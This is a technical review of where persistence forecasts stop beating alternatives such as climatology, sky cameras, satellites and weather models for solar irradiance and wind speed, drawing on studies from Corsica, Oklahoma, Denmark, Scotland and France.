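The station data are a poor test of Voyant and colleagues' claim that persistence fails beyond the first hour. Only one of the 12 horizons, 30 minutes, is shorter than an hour, and half-hourly readings don't capture the passing clouds that most affect forecasts a few minutes ahead. The experiment can show that the disadvantage of persistence grows between 30 minutes and six hours, but not how well persistence works at horizons under 30 minutes.

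*NICEk Metrics* (Voyant, Despotovic and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, suggests why the first hour might be different. It argues that irradiance is close enough to stationary within an hour for the simple error formula, 2σ²(1 − ρ), to be a reasonable approximation, because passing clouds cause most of the variation over such short intervals while the variance stays fairly stable. This is plausible for a few minutes around noon, but less so for half an hour in mid-morning, when clear-sky irradiance near an equinox can rise by 12%.

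The same study tested one-step persistence on 90 winter days of irradiance from Ajaccio in Corsica, using time steps from five minutes to a day. The nRMSE ranged from 4.7% to 28.8% of mean irradiance depending on the time step, so an error reported for one-step persistence means little unless the length of the step is also given.

The artificial series don't fill the gap below one hour. Their cycle is perfectly regular, whereas real sunrise times change through the year, and this regularity favours cyclic persistence and BLEND. However, their clouds never last more than ten steps. Real settled weather can last for days, which makes yesterday's value more useful than in the simulation, so the short-lived clouds put both methods at a disadvantage.

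The results from the 68 stations are not independent, because a weather front that crosses Spain affects many of them within a day or two, and they all share the same test year. An unusually clear summer could improve cyclic persistence's scores at many stations at once. Tests in other climates and over several years would better show how far the ranking generalises.

Neither experiment uses wind data. The artificial series have a night of exact zeros and a peak of the same height in every cycle before the noise is applied, and wind speed has neither feature. Voyant and colleagues suggest that their method should also work for wind power, and they claim that persistence fails for wind beyond the first hour, but the evidence for both has to come from other studies.

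## Where persistence stops working for solar radiation

Persistence stops being a good forecast at the horizon where an available alternative becomes more accurate. For solar radiation, that horizon can be as short as two minutes if the alternative is a forecast based on camera images of the clouds, or several hours if it is the average for that time of day. The horizon also depends on the form of persistence. Simple persistence soon loses accuracy as the sun moves, while smart persistence should fail only when the clouds change, provided that the clear-sky index removes the daily cycle.

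### The cycle in measured irradiance

In *Cyclostationary Models of Solar Irradiance* (American Statistical Association conference proceedings, 2015), Haley and Anitescu looked for a daily cycle in 2,048 hourly readings from Bondville, Illinois. They treated the record as a sum of waves of different frequencies. These waves are uncorrelated in a stationary series, but if the statistics repeat every 24 hours, waves whose frequencies differ by exactly one, two or three cycles a day can be correlated. The Bondville record had strong correlations at these offsets and much weaker ones between them.

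That is clear evidence of a daily cycle, but it doesn't show which statistics have one. Haley and Anitescu appear to have left the average daily curve in the data, and they acknowledge that a periodic mean can show up in this kind of picture, so the variance and correlations could have been constant.

Haley and Anitescu then fitted two models to hourly data from Desert Rock, Nevada. The first was a stationary autoregression on the last two readings, and its forecast was useless. They blame the fitted coefficients, which they say make the model non-stationary, but coefficients of 1.058 and −0.182 satisfy the conditions for stationarity. A simpler explanation is that the model has no input for the time of day. Its forecast drifts towards a constant, closing about 16% of the remaining gap each hour, and doesn't reproduce the daily cycle.

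The second model treated each day as a block of 24 numbers and predicted it from the two previous days. It reproduced the daily peak, although the peaks seemed to grow over a five-day forecast. The first model's errors still had a daily rhythm, but the second's did not. This comparison shows that a forecast needs to account for the daily cycle, but Haley and Anitescu published no error scores, so we can't tell how much accuracy doing so adds.

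In *A cyclostationary model for temporal forecasting and simulation*, Das, Genton and colleagues (2021) analyzed 33 days of hourly irradiance from Thuwal, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, in June and early July 2013. The mean, the standard deviation and the correlation between hours all varied with the time of day.

Their fitted model shows what the cycle does to a forecast. They first subtracted the irradiance expected from the sun's height and the dust in the air, along with each hour's average error. For the remaining anomaly, they estimated the multiplier that best predicts the next hour's anomaly from the current one:

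| From | To | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 07:00 | 6.7 |
| 07:00 | 08:00 | 2.3 |
| 08:00 | 09:00 | 1.8 |
| 09:00 onwards | each hour to 15:00 | 0.93 to 1.08 |

These multipliers are measured versions of b\*, the ideal slope in the worked example. From 09:00 onwards, carrying the anomaly forward unchanged is nearly the best one-hour forecast. Before then, it predicts far too small an anomaly, because a small anomaly just after sunrise becomes a large one as the sun climbs.

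Each multiplier is based on only 31 mornings. Das and colleagues held out the last two days for testing and plotted their forecasts alongside those of a stationary model. The stationary model was visibly worse and sometimes predicted negative irradiance. However, they didn't test persistence, and their forecast formula uses the dust measured at the target hour, which a forecaster would not yet know. The study is therefore better evidence about the cycle than about forecast accuracy.

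The cycle also appears at finer resolution. The method in *A Nonstationary and Non-Gaussian Moving Average Model for Solar Irradiance* generates minute-by-minute values from coarser data and lets both the mean and the covariance change with the hour and the season.

### What the clear-sky index leaves behind

Most solar forecasters model the clear-sky index instead of irradiance, according to *Complex-Valued Time Series Based Solar Irradiance Forecast* (2022). They hope that irradiance is a known daily curve multiplied by a stationary cloud factor. If so, dividing by the curve leaves only the cloud factor, and ordinary methods for stationary series apply.

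Testing this hope doesn't require a clear-sky model. Dividing every 09:00 reading by one number and every noon reading by another changes their means and spreads but not the correlation between them. If the cloud factor is stationary, the correlation between readings three hours apart must be the same at every hour in the raw data.

Das and colleagues tested this for each gap between readings and rejected it every time. Voyant, de Gooijer and Notton (2018), in *Periodic Autoregressive Forecasting of Global Solar Irradiation Without Knowledge-based Model Implementation*, ran a similar test on longer records from Corsica, 11 years from Ajaccio and six from Bastia. They rejected equal correlations for every gap from 1 to 30 hours, with p-values below 0.001.

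The Corsican test pools the whole year, but the sun is up in the earliest hours only in summer, so correlations could differ between hours even if clouds behaved the same all day. The Saudi record mostly avoids this problem because it covers a few weeks around the solstice, when the time of sunrise hardly changes, but it is short and comes from a place with little cloud. Since the two tests have different weaknesses and their results agree, the index's correlations probably do still have a daily cycle.

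In the Corsican study, Voyant and his co-authors used a statistical criterion to choose how many earlier readings to use in forecasting each hour of the day. The result was one reading for 11:00 at Ajaccio and between 24 and 26 for the hours nearest sunrise and sunset, enough to reach the same hour on the previous day. This is probably because the last few readings before sunrise are all zero, while the previous day's reading for that hour reflects the time of year.

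A real clear-sky model has errors of its own. It needs the amounts of dust and water vapour in the air, and these can change from hour to hour. Mountains or buildings may block the sun when it is low, instruments are less reliable at those angles, and the model's clock may not match the station's. Forecasters therefore often discard readings taken when the sun is less than 5° or 10° above the horizon, although solar plants still produce power then.

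Voyant and colleagues tested the effect of a bad setting by fixing the haze in the Ajaccio model at an unrealistically high level. The nRMSE of smart persistence one hour ahead rose from 19.8% to 23.9% of mean irradiance, and that of an autoregression on the index rose from 19.7% to 24.8%. Simple persistence had an nRMSE of 34.1%, so even a poor clear-sky curve removes most of the error from the sun's movement.

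With enough data, a model can also learn the daily cycle without dividing by clear-sky irradiance, as the autoregression on raw irradiance did in the 2025 Spanish study. The clear-sky index is most useful for forecasts such as smart persistence, which are not fitted to past data.

### The first hour

Simple persistence ignores the sun's movement, which adds little error over a few minutes. On a cloudless day near an equinox, this movement alone produces an nRMSE of about 7% of mean irradiance at 15 minutes, 15% at half an hour and 29% at an hour. Errors from independent causes add as squares, so if changing clouds contributed 20% at each of these horizons, the sun's movement would raise the total to 21% at 15 minutes and 35% at an hour.

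*Use of physics to improve solar forecast* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested persistence forecasts on measurements taken every 15 minutes from 1998 to 2014 at the Southern Great Plains site in Oklahoma. Simple persistence was about as accurate as more elaborate versions at horizons under an hour, but quickly fell behind them at longer horizons. Smart persistence three hours ahead was roughly as accurate as simple persistence one hour ahead.

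Smart persistence also has trouble in the first hour, because clouds can cover or uncover the sun within seconds. Cameras can detect approaching clouds. An international exercise summarised by Lorenz and colleagues compared five camera systems at Almería in southern Spain over 28 days in autumn 2019, at horizons from one to 20 minutes. Two of the five had a lower RMSE than smart persistence in every type of cloud and at every horizon. All five beat it at horizons beyond several minutes in most types of cloud. Under clear skies, cameras and persistence did about equally well because there were no clouds to detect.

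At eight sites in Freiburg, in southern Germany, camera forecasts were more accurate than smart persistence beyond about two minutes ahead. Forecasts from satellite images, interpolated to one-minute steps, were more accurate beyond about five minutes. The satellite result is surprising because a satellite estimate of present irradiance is much less accurate than a reading on the ground.

The one-minute resolution probably explains it. A single minute's reading may catch a gap between two clouds, and persistence then forecasts full sun for the next quarter of an hour. A satellite forecast is smoother and avoids that mistake. In a comparison at 18 other German sites, where each value covered 15 minutes, the satellite forecasts became more accurate than smart persistence only at a lead time of 30 minutes. The averaging had already removed many of the gaps. A crossing point in minutes is therefore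 hard to interpret unless the averaging period of the data is also given.

Smoothing can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Lorenz and colleagues point out that neural networks trained to predict irradiance directly from sky images often have a low RMSE because they behave like a "very smart persistence model". They predict values between sun and shade and miss the sudden ramps that the operator bought the camera to forecast. A network can therefore have a lower RMSE than persistence at ten minutes without predicting the next cloud.

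### Splitting the cloud effect in two

In the Oklahoma study, Liu and colleagues tried to improve persistence without cameras. The clear-sky index falls below 1 by roughly the cloud fraction (the share of the sky that clouds cover) times the cloud albedo (the share of sunlight that clouds reflect). Smart persistence assumes that this product stays constant. Liu and colleagues used measurements of direct sunlight to estimate the two quantities separately. Their best forecast of total irradiance kept the cloud fraction at its latest value and used a weighted average of five recent values for the albedo.

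This forecast's RMSE six hours ahead was 68% lower than that of simple persistence and 29% lower than that of smart persistence. The gain over smart persistence was small at short horizons and grew at longer ones.

Cloud physics may explain only part of the improvement. The new forecast averages several readings where smart persistence uses one, and averaging alone reduces RMSE when the latest reading is a poor guide. Liu and colleagues' diagnosis supports this explanation. At horizons where the new forecasts beat smart persistence, they did so because they had less bias and varied less, not because they were better correlated with the outcome. The smart persistence forecasts varied more as the horizon grew, so the magnified anomaly from the worked example also appears in 17 years of data.

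CLIPER on the clear-sky index corrects that fault by pulling the index towards its average. The study didn't include CLIPER, so we can't tell from its results whether separating fraction from albedo works better than simply giving the latest reading less weight.

### One to six hours

The Corsican study has the most useful numbers for forecasts a few hours ahead, because it includes the average for each hour and date alongside three forms of persistence. Voyant and colleagues tested every method on a final year of hourly data, leaving out readings taken when the sun was less than 10° above the horizon. The table gives the nRMSE as a percentage of mean irradiance and, for periodic autoregression, shows the better of two versions.

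| Forecast | Ajaccio, 1 h | 3 h | 6 h | Bastia, 1 h | 3 h | 6 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly climatology | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Simple persistence | 34.1 | 79.7 | 114.5 | 36.1 | 82.6 | 116.8 |
| Smart persistence | 19.8 | 43.0 | 83.5 | 24.4 | 55.5 | 98.2 |
| Anomaly persistence | 19.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 | 21.0 | 33.8 | 37.8 |
| Neural network on the index | 19.6 | 30.3 | 35.4 | 22.4 | 32.7 | 36.8 |
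| Periodic autoregression | 18.4 | 29.8 | 33.5 | 19.7 | 30.0 | 34.1 |

Simple persistence is about as accurate as hourly climatology one hour ahead, but far less accurate three hours ahead. This is the best direct support for the claim that it fails for sunlight beyond the first hour. Most of its one-hour error comes from the sun's movement, which alone would cause a 29% error on a cloudless equinox day.

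Linear interpolation between the hourly results suggests that smart persistence is more accurate than climatology up to about 2.4 hours ahead in Ajaccio and 1.7 hours in Bastia. Anomaly persistence remains more accurate than climatology up to about 5.7 and 3.9 hours. The gap between the two methods is much wider than any in the worked example.

Sunrise probably causes the extra error in smart persistence. A forecast for 10:00 made six hours ahead is made before sunrise, when smart persistence has to divide zero by zero. The reported errors are consistent with the program forecasting zero in such cases. On a cloudless equinox day, forecasting zero for the first six hours of daylight would alone give an nRMSE of about 79%. Adding the cloud error, as measured by anomaly persistence, brings the total to 86%, close to the 83.5% reported for Ajaccio. The same calculation for three hours ahead gives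 45%, compared with a reported 43%.

Anomaly persistence has no such problem, because before dawn it forecasts the average. In the Oklahoma study, which discarded forecasts of 1 W/m² or less, smart persistence had an RMSE at six hours that was 55% below that of simple persistence, compared with 27% in Ajaccio.

The Corsican crossing points for smart persistence therefore mostly reflect forecasts issued before sunrise. They matter to an operator who needs a forecast at 05:00, who can use climatology until the sun is up. They are a poor measure of how long a daytime sky stays the same, and forecasts issued in daylight should cross climatology later than 2.4 hours ahead.

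The climatology forecast could also have been more accurate. Voyant and colleagues averaged each hour of each calendar date over the training years, so every average used ten values at Ajaccio and five at Bastia. With so few values, sampling error raises the RMSE of climatology by about 5% at Ajaccio and 10% at Bastia. Averaging over neighbouring dates as well would have removed most of this error, and climatology would have started to beat simple and smart persistence at slightly shorter horizons.

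Periodic autoregression was the most accurate method at every horizon in both towns. At six hours in Ajaccio, its error was 60% lower than smart persistence's but only 6% lower than climatology's. The 6% is the better measure of how much information about the day's weather improved its forecasts.

Periodic autoregression's success in Corsica seems surprising, because it was in the worst group on the artificial series. In Corsica it had five or ten years of data, and the criterion kept the number of weights small for most of the day. Subtracting the averages also helped. Without that step, its one-hour error at Ajaccio was 21.3%, worse than smart persistence. So a good part of its advantage comes from a table of averages that any naive forecast could also use.

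### Satellites and weather models

All the methods in the Corsican table use only the station's own past data, but satellites can track clouds before they arrive. Lorenz and colleagues describe a test of satellite forecasts at six sites in Uruguay, with hourly data from 2015 and 2016. From one to five hours ahead, the forecasts beat both persistence and a combination of persistence and climatology, which is harder to beat than persistence alone. The advantage was clear beyond two hours.

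At seven sites in the United States, satellite forecasts were as accurate as smart persistence or slightly better at one hour ahead, and clearly better at longer horizons. Smart persistence was more accurate than weather models for the first one to three hours, depending on the model. Satellite forecasts were more accurate than weather models for the first two to five hours, so persistence has usually stopped being competitive some time before a weather model becomes the best single source.

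Persistence is still useful in combined forecasts after the crossing point, where it stops being the best single forecast, because the latest reading can still contain information that the others lack. In Germany, a regression combined smart persistence, satellite forecasts and a weather model, using weights that changed with the horizon. It had a lower RMSE than any of the three alone at every horizon up to six hours.

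In a 2023 study of the United States, Liu and colleagues (not the Oklahoma group) show why the crossings cluster in the first few hours. They used two years of satellite-derived irradiance to calculate the error of CLIPER on the clear-sky index across the country. For a given place, this error depends on the horizon only through the autocorrelation of the index. They fitted a smooth curve to the autocorrelations, using a procedure Dazhi Yang had set out earlier, to obtain an error for any horizon.

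CLIPER's RMSE serves as an upper bound, since a forecaster with a higher RMSE would do better to use CLIPER. The bound rises steeply over the first six hours and flattens out within 24, because the present state of the sky adds little to forecasts further ahead. Maps of the bound for one, two and three days ahead are almost indistinguishable.

The lower bound comes from comparing the main run of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' model with 50 runs started from slightly different conditions. If small initial differences grow large, no forecast can be very accurate. Here they grew only slightly in the first six hours. Weather models therefore overtake persistence mainly because persistence gets worse, while their own errors barely change.

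The two bounds therefore leave more room for improvement at six hours than at one hour or three days, so beating a good baseline by a wide margin is easier at six hours than at one hour.

Liu and colleagues write that in theory no forecast can fall below the lower bound, but the bound is less firm than that suggests because it comes from the behaviour of one model with its own starting errors. They expect extra local observations to reduce those errors, which would lower the bound. The upper bound is firmer because anyone can compute it from a record of the clear-sky index.

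No single naive forecast is best throughout this range. Voyant and colleagues also found in their 2022 benchmarks paper that the best naive method depended on both the series and the horizon.

### The day ahead

Dazhi Yang's *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* (2019) tested naive day-ahead forecasts under operational conditions. Yang made hourly forecasts for 32 sites around the world over one year and compared climatology, persistence and their linear combination.

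Yang recommends combining persistence of the clear-sky index with climatology, but the combination improves little on climatology alone when the correlation between the index at the two times is low. At a correlation of 0.3, the RMSE of persistence is 18% above that of climatology, and the combination's is 5% below it. At a correlation of 0.1, persistence is 34% above and the combination only 0.5% below.

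For day-ahead forecasts, replacing persistence alone matters much more than choosing between climatology and CLIPER, which combines climatology with persistence, at least where one day's clouds do little to predict the next day's. An earlier study by Yang and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues discuss, found that CLIPER's advantage over climatology almost disappears in less than 24 hours.

Weather models are better than any of these. Lorenz and colleagues summarise a comparison at 34 sites in the United States, Canada and Europe, with data from 2007 to 2010. The weather models clearly beat persistence from the first day onwards, and the models' errors grew only slightly over three days. The models have improved since, so the margin is probably wider today.

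### How cloudiness moves the crossing points

Smart persistence plausibly works for longer in sunny places, because a clear sky is likely to stay clear. Simple persistence can stop working sooner there, because the sun moves just as fast as it does elsewhere and the average for each hour of the day is already a very accurate forecast.

In the worked example, mean irradiance rose by 60 W/m² between 09:00 and 09:30, the standard deviation was about 120 W/m², and simple persistence comfortably beat the hourly average. In a desert with the same rise but a standard deviation of only 40 W/m² at both times, persistence would lose to the hourly average after half an hour, however steady the sky. To win, it would need a correlation above 1.6, and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

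The two Corsican towns fit this pattern only loosely. Bastia is cloudier than Ajaccio, and climatology became more accurate than smart and anomaly persistence at shorter forecast horizons there. But Voyant and colleagues also found the clear-sky model harder to set for Bastia, and the town's training record was half as long. Climatology overtook simple persistence at about one hour in both towns.

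Cloudiness strongly affects the size of the errors across the United States. CLIPER's RMSE is much lower in California, Nevada and Arizona than in the cloudier east. The usual climate classes are a poor substitute for cloudiness because they are based mainly on temperature and rainfall. Liu and colleagues note that arid climates have lower errors and that the other classes are hard to tell apart.

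A better model can't always improve more on the baseline where errors are lower. In California the weather model's errors are also small, so the ratio between the two bounds is not always more favourable than elsewhere. On a perfectly clear day the ratio means little, because persistence of the index is already almost exact. A skill score averaged over a sunny year therefore depends heavily on a minority of cloudy days.

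The table collects the measured crossing points and error reductions. "Smart" includes the version that averages recent values of the index.

| Horizon | Form of persistence | What beats it | By how much, or from when | Site and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Smart | Sky cameras | From about 2 minutes | Freiburg, 8 sites; Lorenz and colleagues |
| Minutes | Smart | Satellite forecasts in one-minute steps | From about 5 minutes | Freiburg, 8 sites; Lorenz and colleagues |
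| Under 1 hour | Smart | Satellite forecasts in 15-minute steps | From 30 minutes | Germany, 18 sites; Lorenz and colleagues |
| 1 hour | Smart | Periodic autoregression | RMSE 7% lower in Ajaccio, 19% in Bastia | Corsica; Voyant and colleagues |
| 1–2 hours | Simple | Hourly climatology | Level at 1 hour; RMSE about 40% lower at 2 hours | Corsica; Voyant and colleagues |
| 1–3 hours | Smart | Weather models | From 1 to 3 hours, depending on the model | United States, 7 sites; Lorenz and colleagues |
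| 1–3 hours | Smart, including forecasts issued before dawn | Hourly climatology | From 2.4 hours in Ajaccio, 1.7 in Bastia | Corsica; Voyant and colleagues |
| 1–5 hours | Persistence combined with climatology | Satellite forecasts | From 1 hour, clearly beyond 2 | Uruguay, 6 sites; Lorenz and colleagues |
| 4–6 hours | Anomaly | Hourly climatology | From 5.7 hours in Ajaccio, 3.9 in Bastia | Corsica; Voyant and colleagues |
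| 6 hours | Simple | Separate cloud fraction and albedo | RMSE 68% lower | Oklahoma; Liu and colleagues, 2021 |
| 6 hours | Smart | Separate cloud fraction and albedo | RMSE 29% lower | Oklahoma; Liu and colleagues, 2021 |
| Day ahead | Persistence alone | Climatology combined with persistence | Recommended as the reference | 32 sites worldwide; Yang's *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* |
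| Day ahead | Persistence, form not specified | Weather models | From the first day | North America and Europe, 34 sites; Lorenz and colleagues |

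## Where persistence stops working for wind

Persistence works for longer with wind than with solar irradiance. In Corsica, simple persistence of irradiance is no better one hour ahead than the average for the target hour. In measured wind records, persistence stays useful well beyond an hour. Weather models generally overtake it between two and six hours ahead, and the long-run average may take about ten hours to do so. Voyant and colleagues, however, claim that persistence fails beyond the first hour for wind speed too, and Hanifi, Liu and colleagues (2020) write in *A Critical Review of Wind Power Forecasting Methods* that its accuracy can deteriorate quickly as the horizon grows.

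### How fast the correlation falls

In 1999, a group from the Technical University of Denmark and Risø National Laboratory argued that persistence is an unreasonable reference for wind power forecasts more than a few hours ahead. They expected it to do well at shorter ranges because the large-scale flow of air changes slowly. They estimated the time scale of that change as 1/f, where f, the Coriolis parameter, measures how strongly the Earth's rotation deflects moving air. If f is 0.0001 per second, 1/f is 10,000 seconds, or about three hours.

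They proposed the correlation-weighted average of persistence and the long-run mean that solar forecasters later adopted under the name CLIPER. Using half-hourly output from a wind farm at Hollandsbjerg in Denmark, they estimated the correlations from a summer and a winter period of about three months each, and the forecast errors from a full year.

The correlation between one half-hour and the next was 0.968 in both seasons. Over short horizons, the correlation across k half-hours was close to 0.968^k. The table extends that rule to a day. It gives each RMSE as a percentage of the standard deviation, so always forecasting the mean gives an error of 100%.

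| Horizon | Correlation | Persistence | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.94 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 hours | 0.82 | 60 | 57 |
| 6 hours | 0.68 | 80 | 74 |
| 12 hours | 0.46 | 104 | 89 |
| 24 hours | 0.21 | 126 | 98 |

On these figures, persistence becomes less accurate than the mean between ten and eleven hours ahead, when the correlation drops below one half. The group recommended replacing persistence with the weighted average much sooner, beyond about three hours, because the two had almost identical measured errors until then. In the table, the weighted average's advantage over persistence is about 5% at three hours and 8% at six.

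The last two rows are rough because the rule fitted the data well only at short horizons. In summer, the measured correlation rose and fell in a clear daily cycle, which the group attributed to the daily variation in wind speed. They advised estimating the correlation separately for each horizon and never using a value from another wind farm.

### Three simple rules on the Scottish coast

In the early 2010s, many wind farm operators still assumed that the wind four hours ahead would be the same as now. Früh (2012), in *Evaluation of simple wind power forecasting methods*, tested that assumption on hourly wind speeds from Machrihanish, on the west coast of Scotland. Früh says the record covers 46 years, but a record starting in 1969 could have covered only about 43. Früh converted the wind speeds to power output using a generic power curve for a hypothetical turbine that starts at 4 metres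 per second, reaches full output at 12 and shuts down at 25.

Früh compared persistence with two other rules:

- **The slope rule** extends the recent trend. It averages the slopes measured from one, two and three hours ago, with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.
- **The daily-cycle rule** is anomaly persistence under another name: it adds the average change between the two hours to the current value.

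Früh reasoned that operators care less about the average error than about the chance that the error stays within a given limit. The chance of forecasting output to within 0.1 of capacity fell from about 65% one hour ahead to about 30% twelve hours ahead.

The slope rule was always the worst by this measure. It treats a gust that lasts an hour as a trend, and extending that trend multiplies the error. If output has been rising by 5% of capacity an hour, the rule forecasts a further rise of 30% of capacity over the next six hours, whether or not the weather is changing.

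The daily-cycle rule beat persistence at every horizon when Früh corrected the wind speed and then converted it to output. When Früh corrected the output directly, the accuracy of the two methods crossed at six hours, with persistence presumably more accurate at shorter horizons.

The power curve may explain this. At 15 metres per second the turbine is already at full output, so raising the forecast wind speed by half a metre per second doesn't change the power forecast. Adding a typical afternoon rise of 0.1 times capacity directly to the output would give 1.1 times capacity, which is impossible. In a calm, the same addition would forecast power even though the turbine isn't turning.

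Four hours ahead, even the wind-speed version was about as poor as the slope rule when Früh required forecasts to be within 0.05 of capacity or closer. It approached the accuracy of persistence only as the margin widened. Persistence has an advantage at narrow margins because it is exactly right whenever a turbine stays idle or at full output.

The autocorrelation of the wind record at Machrihanish showed a weak daily cycle and an only slightly stronger seasonal one. Früh also reports that output was about 0.2 below the monthly mean at night and in the morning, and up to 0.4 above it in the afternoon. These figures are probably fractions of the monthly mean, because if they were fractions of capacity, average output would swing by 60% of capacity every day, which is hard to reconcile with a weak cycle.

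A weak daily cycle is unsurprising on this coast, because Atlantic weather systems arrive at any hour and change the wind far more than the sun's warming of the ground does. Over many years, the effects of these systems largely cancel out in the average for each hour, but they dominate the variation around it. Früh found qualitatively the same results at six other Scottish sites, some sheltered and inland, with daily cycles of different strengths.

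Früh advised operators in similar climates to keep their basic approach or move to much more powerful methods, because small refinements seemed to make forecasts worse. The slope rule supports that advice better than the daily-cycle rule does. Früh left out the long-run mean and the Danish weighted average, so the 12-hour result doesn't show that persistence is a good choice at that horizon. Given the Danish correlations, the mean would have a lower RMSE than persistence. It might still score worse on Früh's measure, since a constant forecast of 30% of capacity is within 10 percentage points of actual output only when output is between 20% and 40%.

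### Sites with a strong daily cycle

Persistence stops working for wind only when the daily cycle is large. If the correlation over three hours is 0.82, as in the Danish table, and the spread stays the same, then by the break-even rule the hourly average beats persistence only when the mean moves by more than 0.8 standard deviations in those three hours. At a site with a standard deviation of 3 metres per second, that is a change of 2.4 metres per second, which few open coasts with passing storms would come close to.

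Local heating can produce larger swings. On a sunny coast, land warms faster than the sea and draws in a sea breeze by afternoon. In mountains, air tends to flow up the valleys by day and down them at night. Baggio, Pujol and colleagues (2025), in *Local wind speed forecasting at short time horizons*, show that the sea breeze's effect varies within Corsica. In Ajaccio, the breeze gives the late-morning wind a pronounced yearly pattern. At Bonifacio, a strait channels stronger and more irregular winds, and the breeze matters much less.

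The variability of wind speed can also have a daily cycle. *Stochastic weather generators for high-frequency wind vector time series* (2026) finds that wind speed and its variability at Lamont, Oklahoma, are both substantially higher by day than at night in all four months examined. The cycle also changes shape with the season. Through most of the night, the typical wind speed stays fairly flat in December and March but drops noticeably in June and September. A model that adds one fixed daily curve to a yearly one can't reproduce this seasonal change.

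The daily wind cycle also varies with height. After sunset the ground cools and the air near it becomes calm, while the air above can speed up because there is less friction to slow it. The resulting night-time jet can strengthen the wind at a turbine's hub while an anemometer near the ground records a lull. Früh used readings from 10 metres above ground and found the same pattern after extrapolating them to turbine height. But a formula that multiplies every reading by the same factor preserves the daily pattern, so it could not reveal a cycle that reverses higher up.

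*The “Weather Intelligence for Renewable Energies” Benchmarking Exercise* (Sperati, Alessandrini and colleagues, 2015) describes a strong daily cycle at a wind farm in the hills of Abruzzo, in central Italy, where average output is 6% higher at midnight than at noon. It reports no such cycle at Klim, on flat land in northern Denmark. Even if the Abruzzo difference is 6% of capacity, and the standard deviation is only 20% of capacity, persistence from noon to midnight needs a correlation of 0.55 to beat the midnight average, instead of 0.50. The change in the mean therefore hurts persistence much less than 12 hours of changing weather does.

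Wind forecasters have corrected for the time of day since the field began. Sperati and colleagues identify a 1984 paper by Brown, Katz and Murphy as the first publication on wind power forecasting. Its method subtracts the average wind speed for each hour of the day, divides by that hour's standard deviation, and fits an autoregression to the result. Torres and colleagues did much the same in Navarre, Spain, in 2005, with a separate model for each calendar month. Standardising wind speed this way, like dividing by a clear-sky curve, leaves any daily cycle in the correlation unchanged.

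Later models let the cycles change shape:

- *Short term forecasting of surface layer wind speed* (2010) removes a daily curve built from three waves, whose shape depends on the season, from hourly winds at Schiphol and Ajaccio. After that, two past readings are enough, and adding more does not improve the forecast.
- *Short-Term Wind Speed Forecasting in Germany* (2015) lets the daily and yearly cycles interact. Its variance also changes over time and can differ between calm and windy conditions.
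- *Day-ahead prediction using time series partitioning with Auto-Regressive model* (2022) goes furthest, using an 80-metre mast in New Mexico with a very strong daily cycle. It splits the day into 144 ten-minute slots and forecasts each from the same slot on earlier days.

Like cyclic persistence, the 144-slot method ignores the current wind. Two comparisons suggest that this is usually a mistake when forecasting wind for the first day. Zambon, Cattaneo and colleagues (2025), in *PeakWeather*, tested both kinds of persistence at Swiss weather stations, where mountain and valley winds should favour yesterday's value. The table gives the mean absolute errors, averaged over horizons up to 24 hours.

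| Quantity | Latest reading | Same hour yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Wind velocity, metres per second | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| Temperature, °C | 3.13 | 2.34 |

For temperature, which has a strong daily cycle, repeating yesterday's value lowers the error by 25% compared with persistence. For wind it raises the error by 5%, although it is slightly more accurate than persistence at the longer horizons. At 24 hours the two forecasts are identical.

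*Novel strategies of Ensemble Model Output Statistics (EMOS)* (2021) reports a similar result for wind speed. Using the midnight observation as the forecast for every hour of the following day gave an average error about 6% lower than repeating the value from the same hour of the previous day. On the second day, the midnight observation gave the higher error, by 3%.

### When weather models overtake persistence

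Weather models are at a disadvantage in the first few hours of a forecast. Giebel, Sørensen and Holttinen (2007) explain in *Forecast error of aggregated wind power* that collecting the observations could take two hours and running the model another two, so even the newest forecast started from observations about four hours old. The model could then need up to six hours to settle after taking in the new data. They report that it was most accurate three to six hours ahead, which is also about where it matched persistence.

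They also write that methods using only past readings usually fall behind weather models after four to six hours, and sometimes after two. The more advanced of these methods improve on persistence by only about 10%. Much of that improvement comes from pulling the forecast towards the mean, which lowers the error score but doesn't always help the user.

In 2005, Madsen and colleagues also cautioned that persistence may be hard to beat for the first four to six hours. Their paper, *A Protocol for Standardazing the performance evaluation*, set out common reference forecasts and scores, and the European project Anemos used it to evaluate more than ten prediction systems.

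Giebel and colleagues summarise the Anemos comparison of forecasting systems at six sites, including flat farmland, a hilly site at Golagh in Ireland and the offshore farm Tunø Knob in Denmark. No system was best at every site or horizon. Those that used live measurements did better at very short horizons, notably at Tunø Knob. At Wusterhusen in Germany, some systems' errors followed an extreme daily pattern, which other systems removed by modelling it.

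Sperati and colleagues later ran the WIRE exercise, which compared forecasts for the wind farms at Abruzzo and Klim but reported no persistence baseline. To prevent cheating, the organisers withheld the farms' output for the first 14 days of each month and scored only those days. This also left every participant without the recent readings that persistence depends on.

One result still indicates how long live readings stay useful. Sperati and colleagues compared the best two forecasts for Klim with the best two from the Anemos project, made about a decade earlier from the same weather model data. The newer forecasts were generally more accurate, but one of the older ones was the most accurate up to five hours ahead, which Sperati and colleagues attribute to its ability to adapt to live data. The two tests covered different periods, so five hours is only an indication. The figure also reflects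 the weather models of 2001 and 2002. When the organisers reran the Klim forecasts with a newer and finer weather model, the average error fell by about half a percentage point of capacity.

In a more recent and more direct test, Baggio and colleagues forecast wind speed one to six hours ahead at 278 stations in south-eastern France, using data from 2016 to 2018. They compared persistence with a linear regression on past readings and with two French weather models, the global ARPEGE and the more detailed regional AROME. Their neural network combined station readings with both weather models. The table converts their published improvements into RMSEs, with persistence set to 100 at each horizon.

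| Forecast | 1 hour | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 100 | 100 |
| Linear regression on past readings | 96 | 87 |
| ARPEGE | 184 | 93 |
| AROME | 149 | 76 |
| Neural network combining all sources | 94 | 55 |

One hour ahead, no method beats persistence by much, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that persistence fails beyond the first hour. At six hours, persistence is the least accurate of the five methods. AROME overtook the regression at about three hours, and it must have overtaken persistence somewhat earlier, because persistence is less accurate than the regression.

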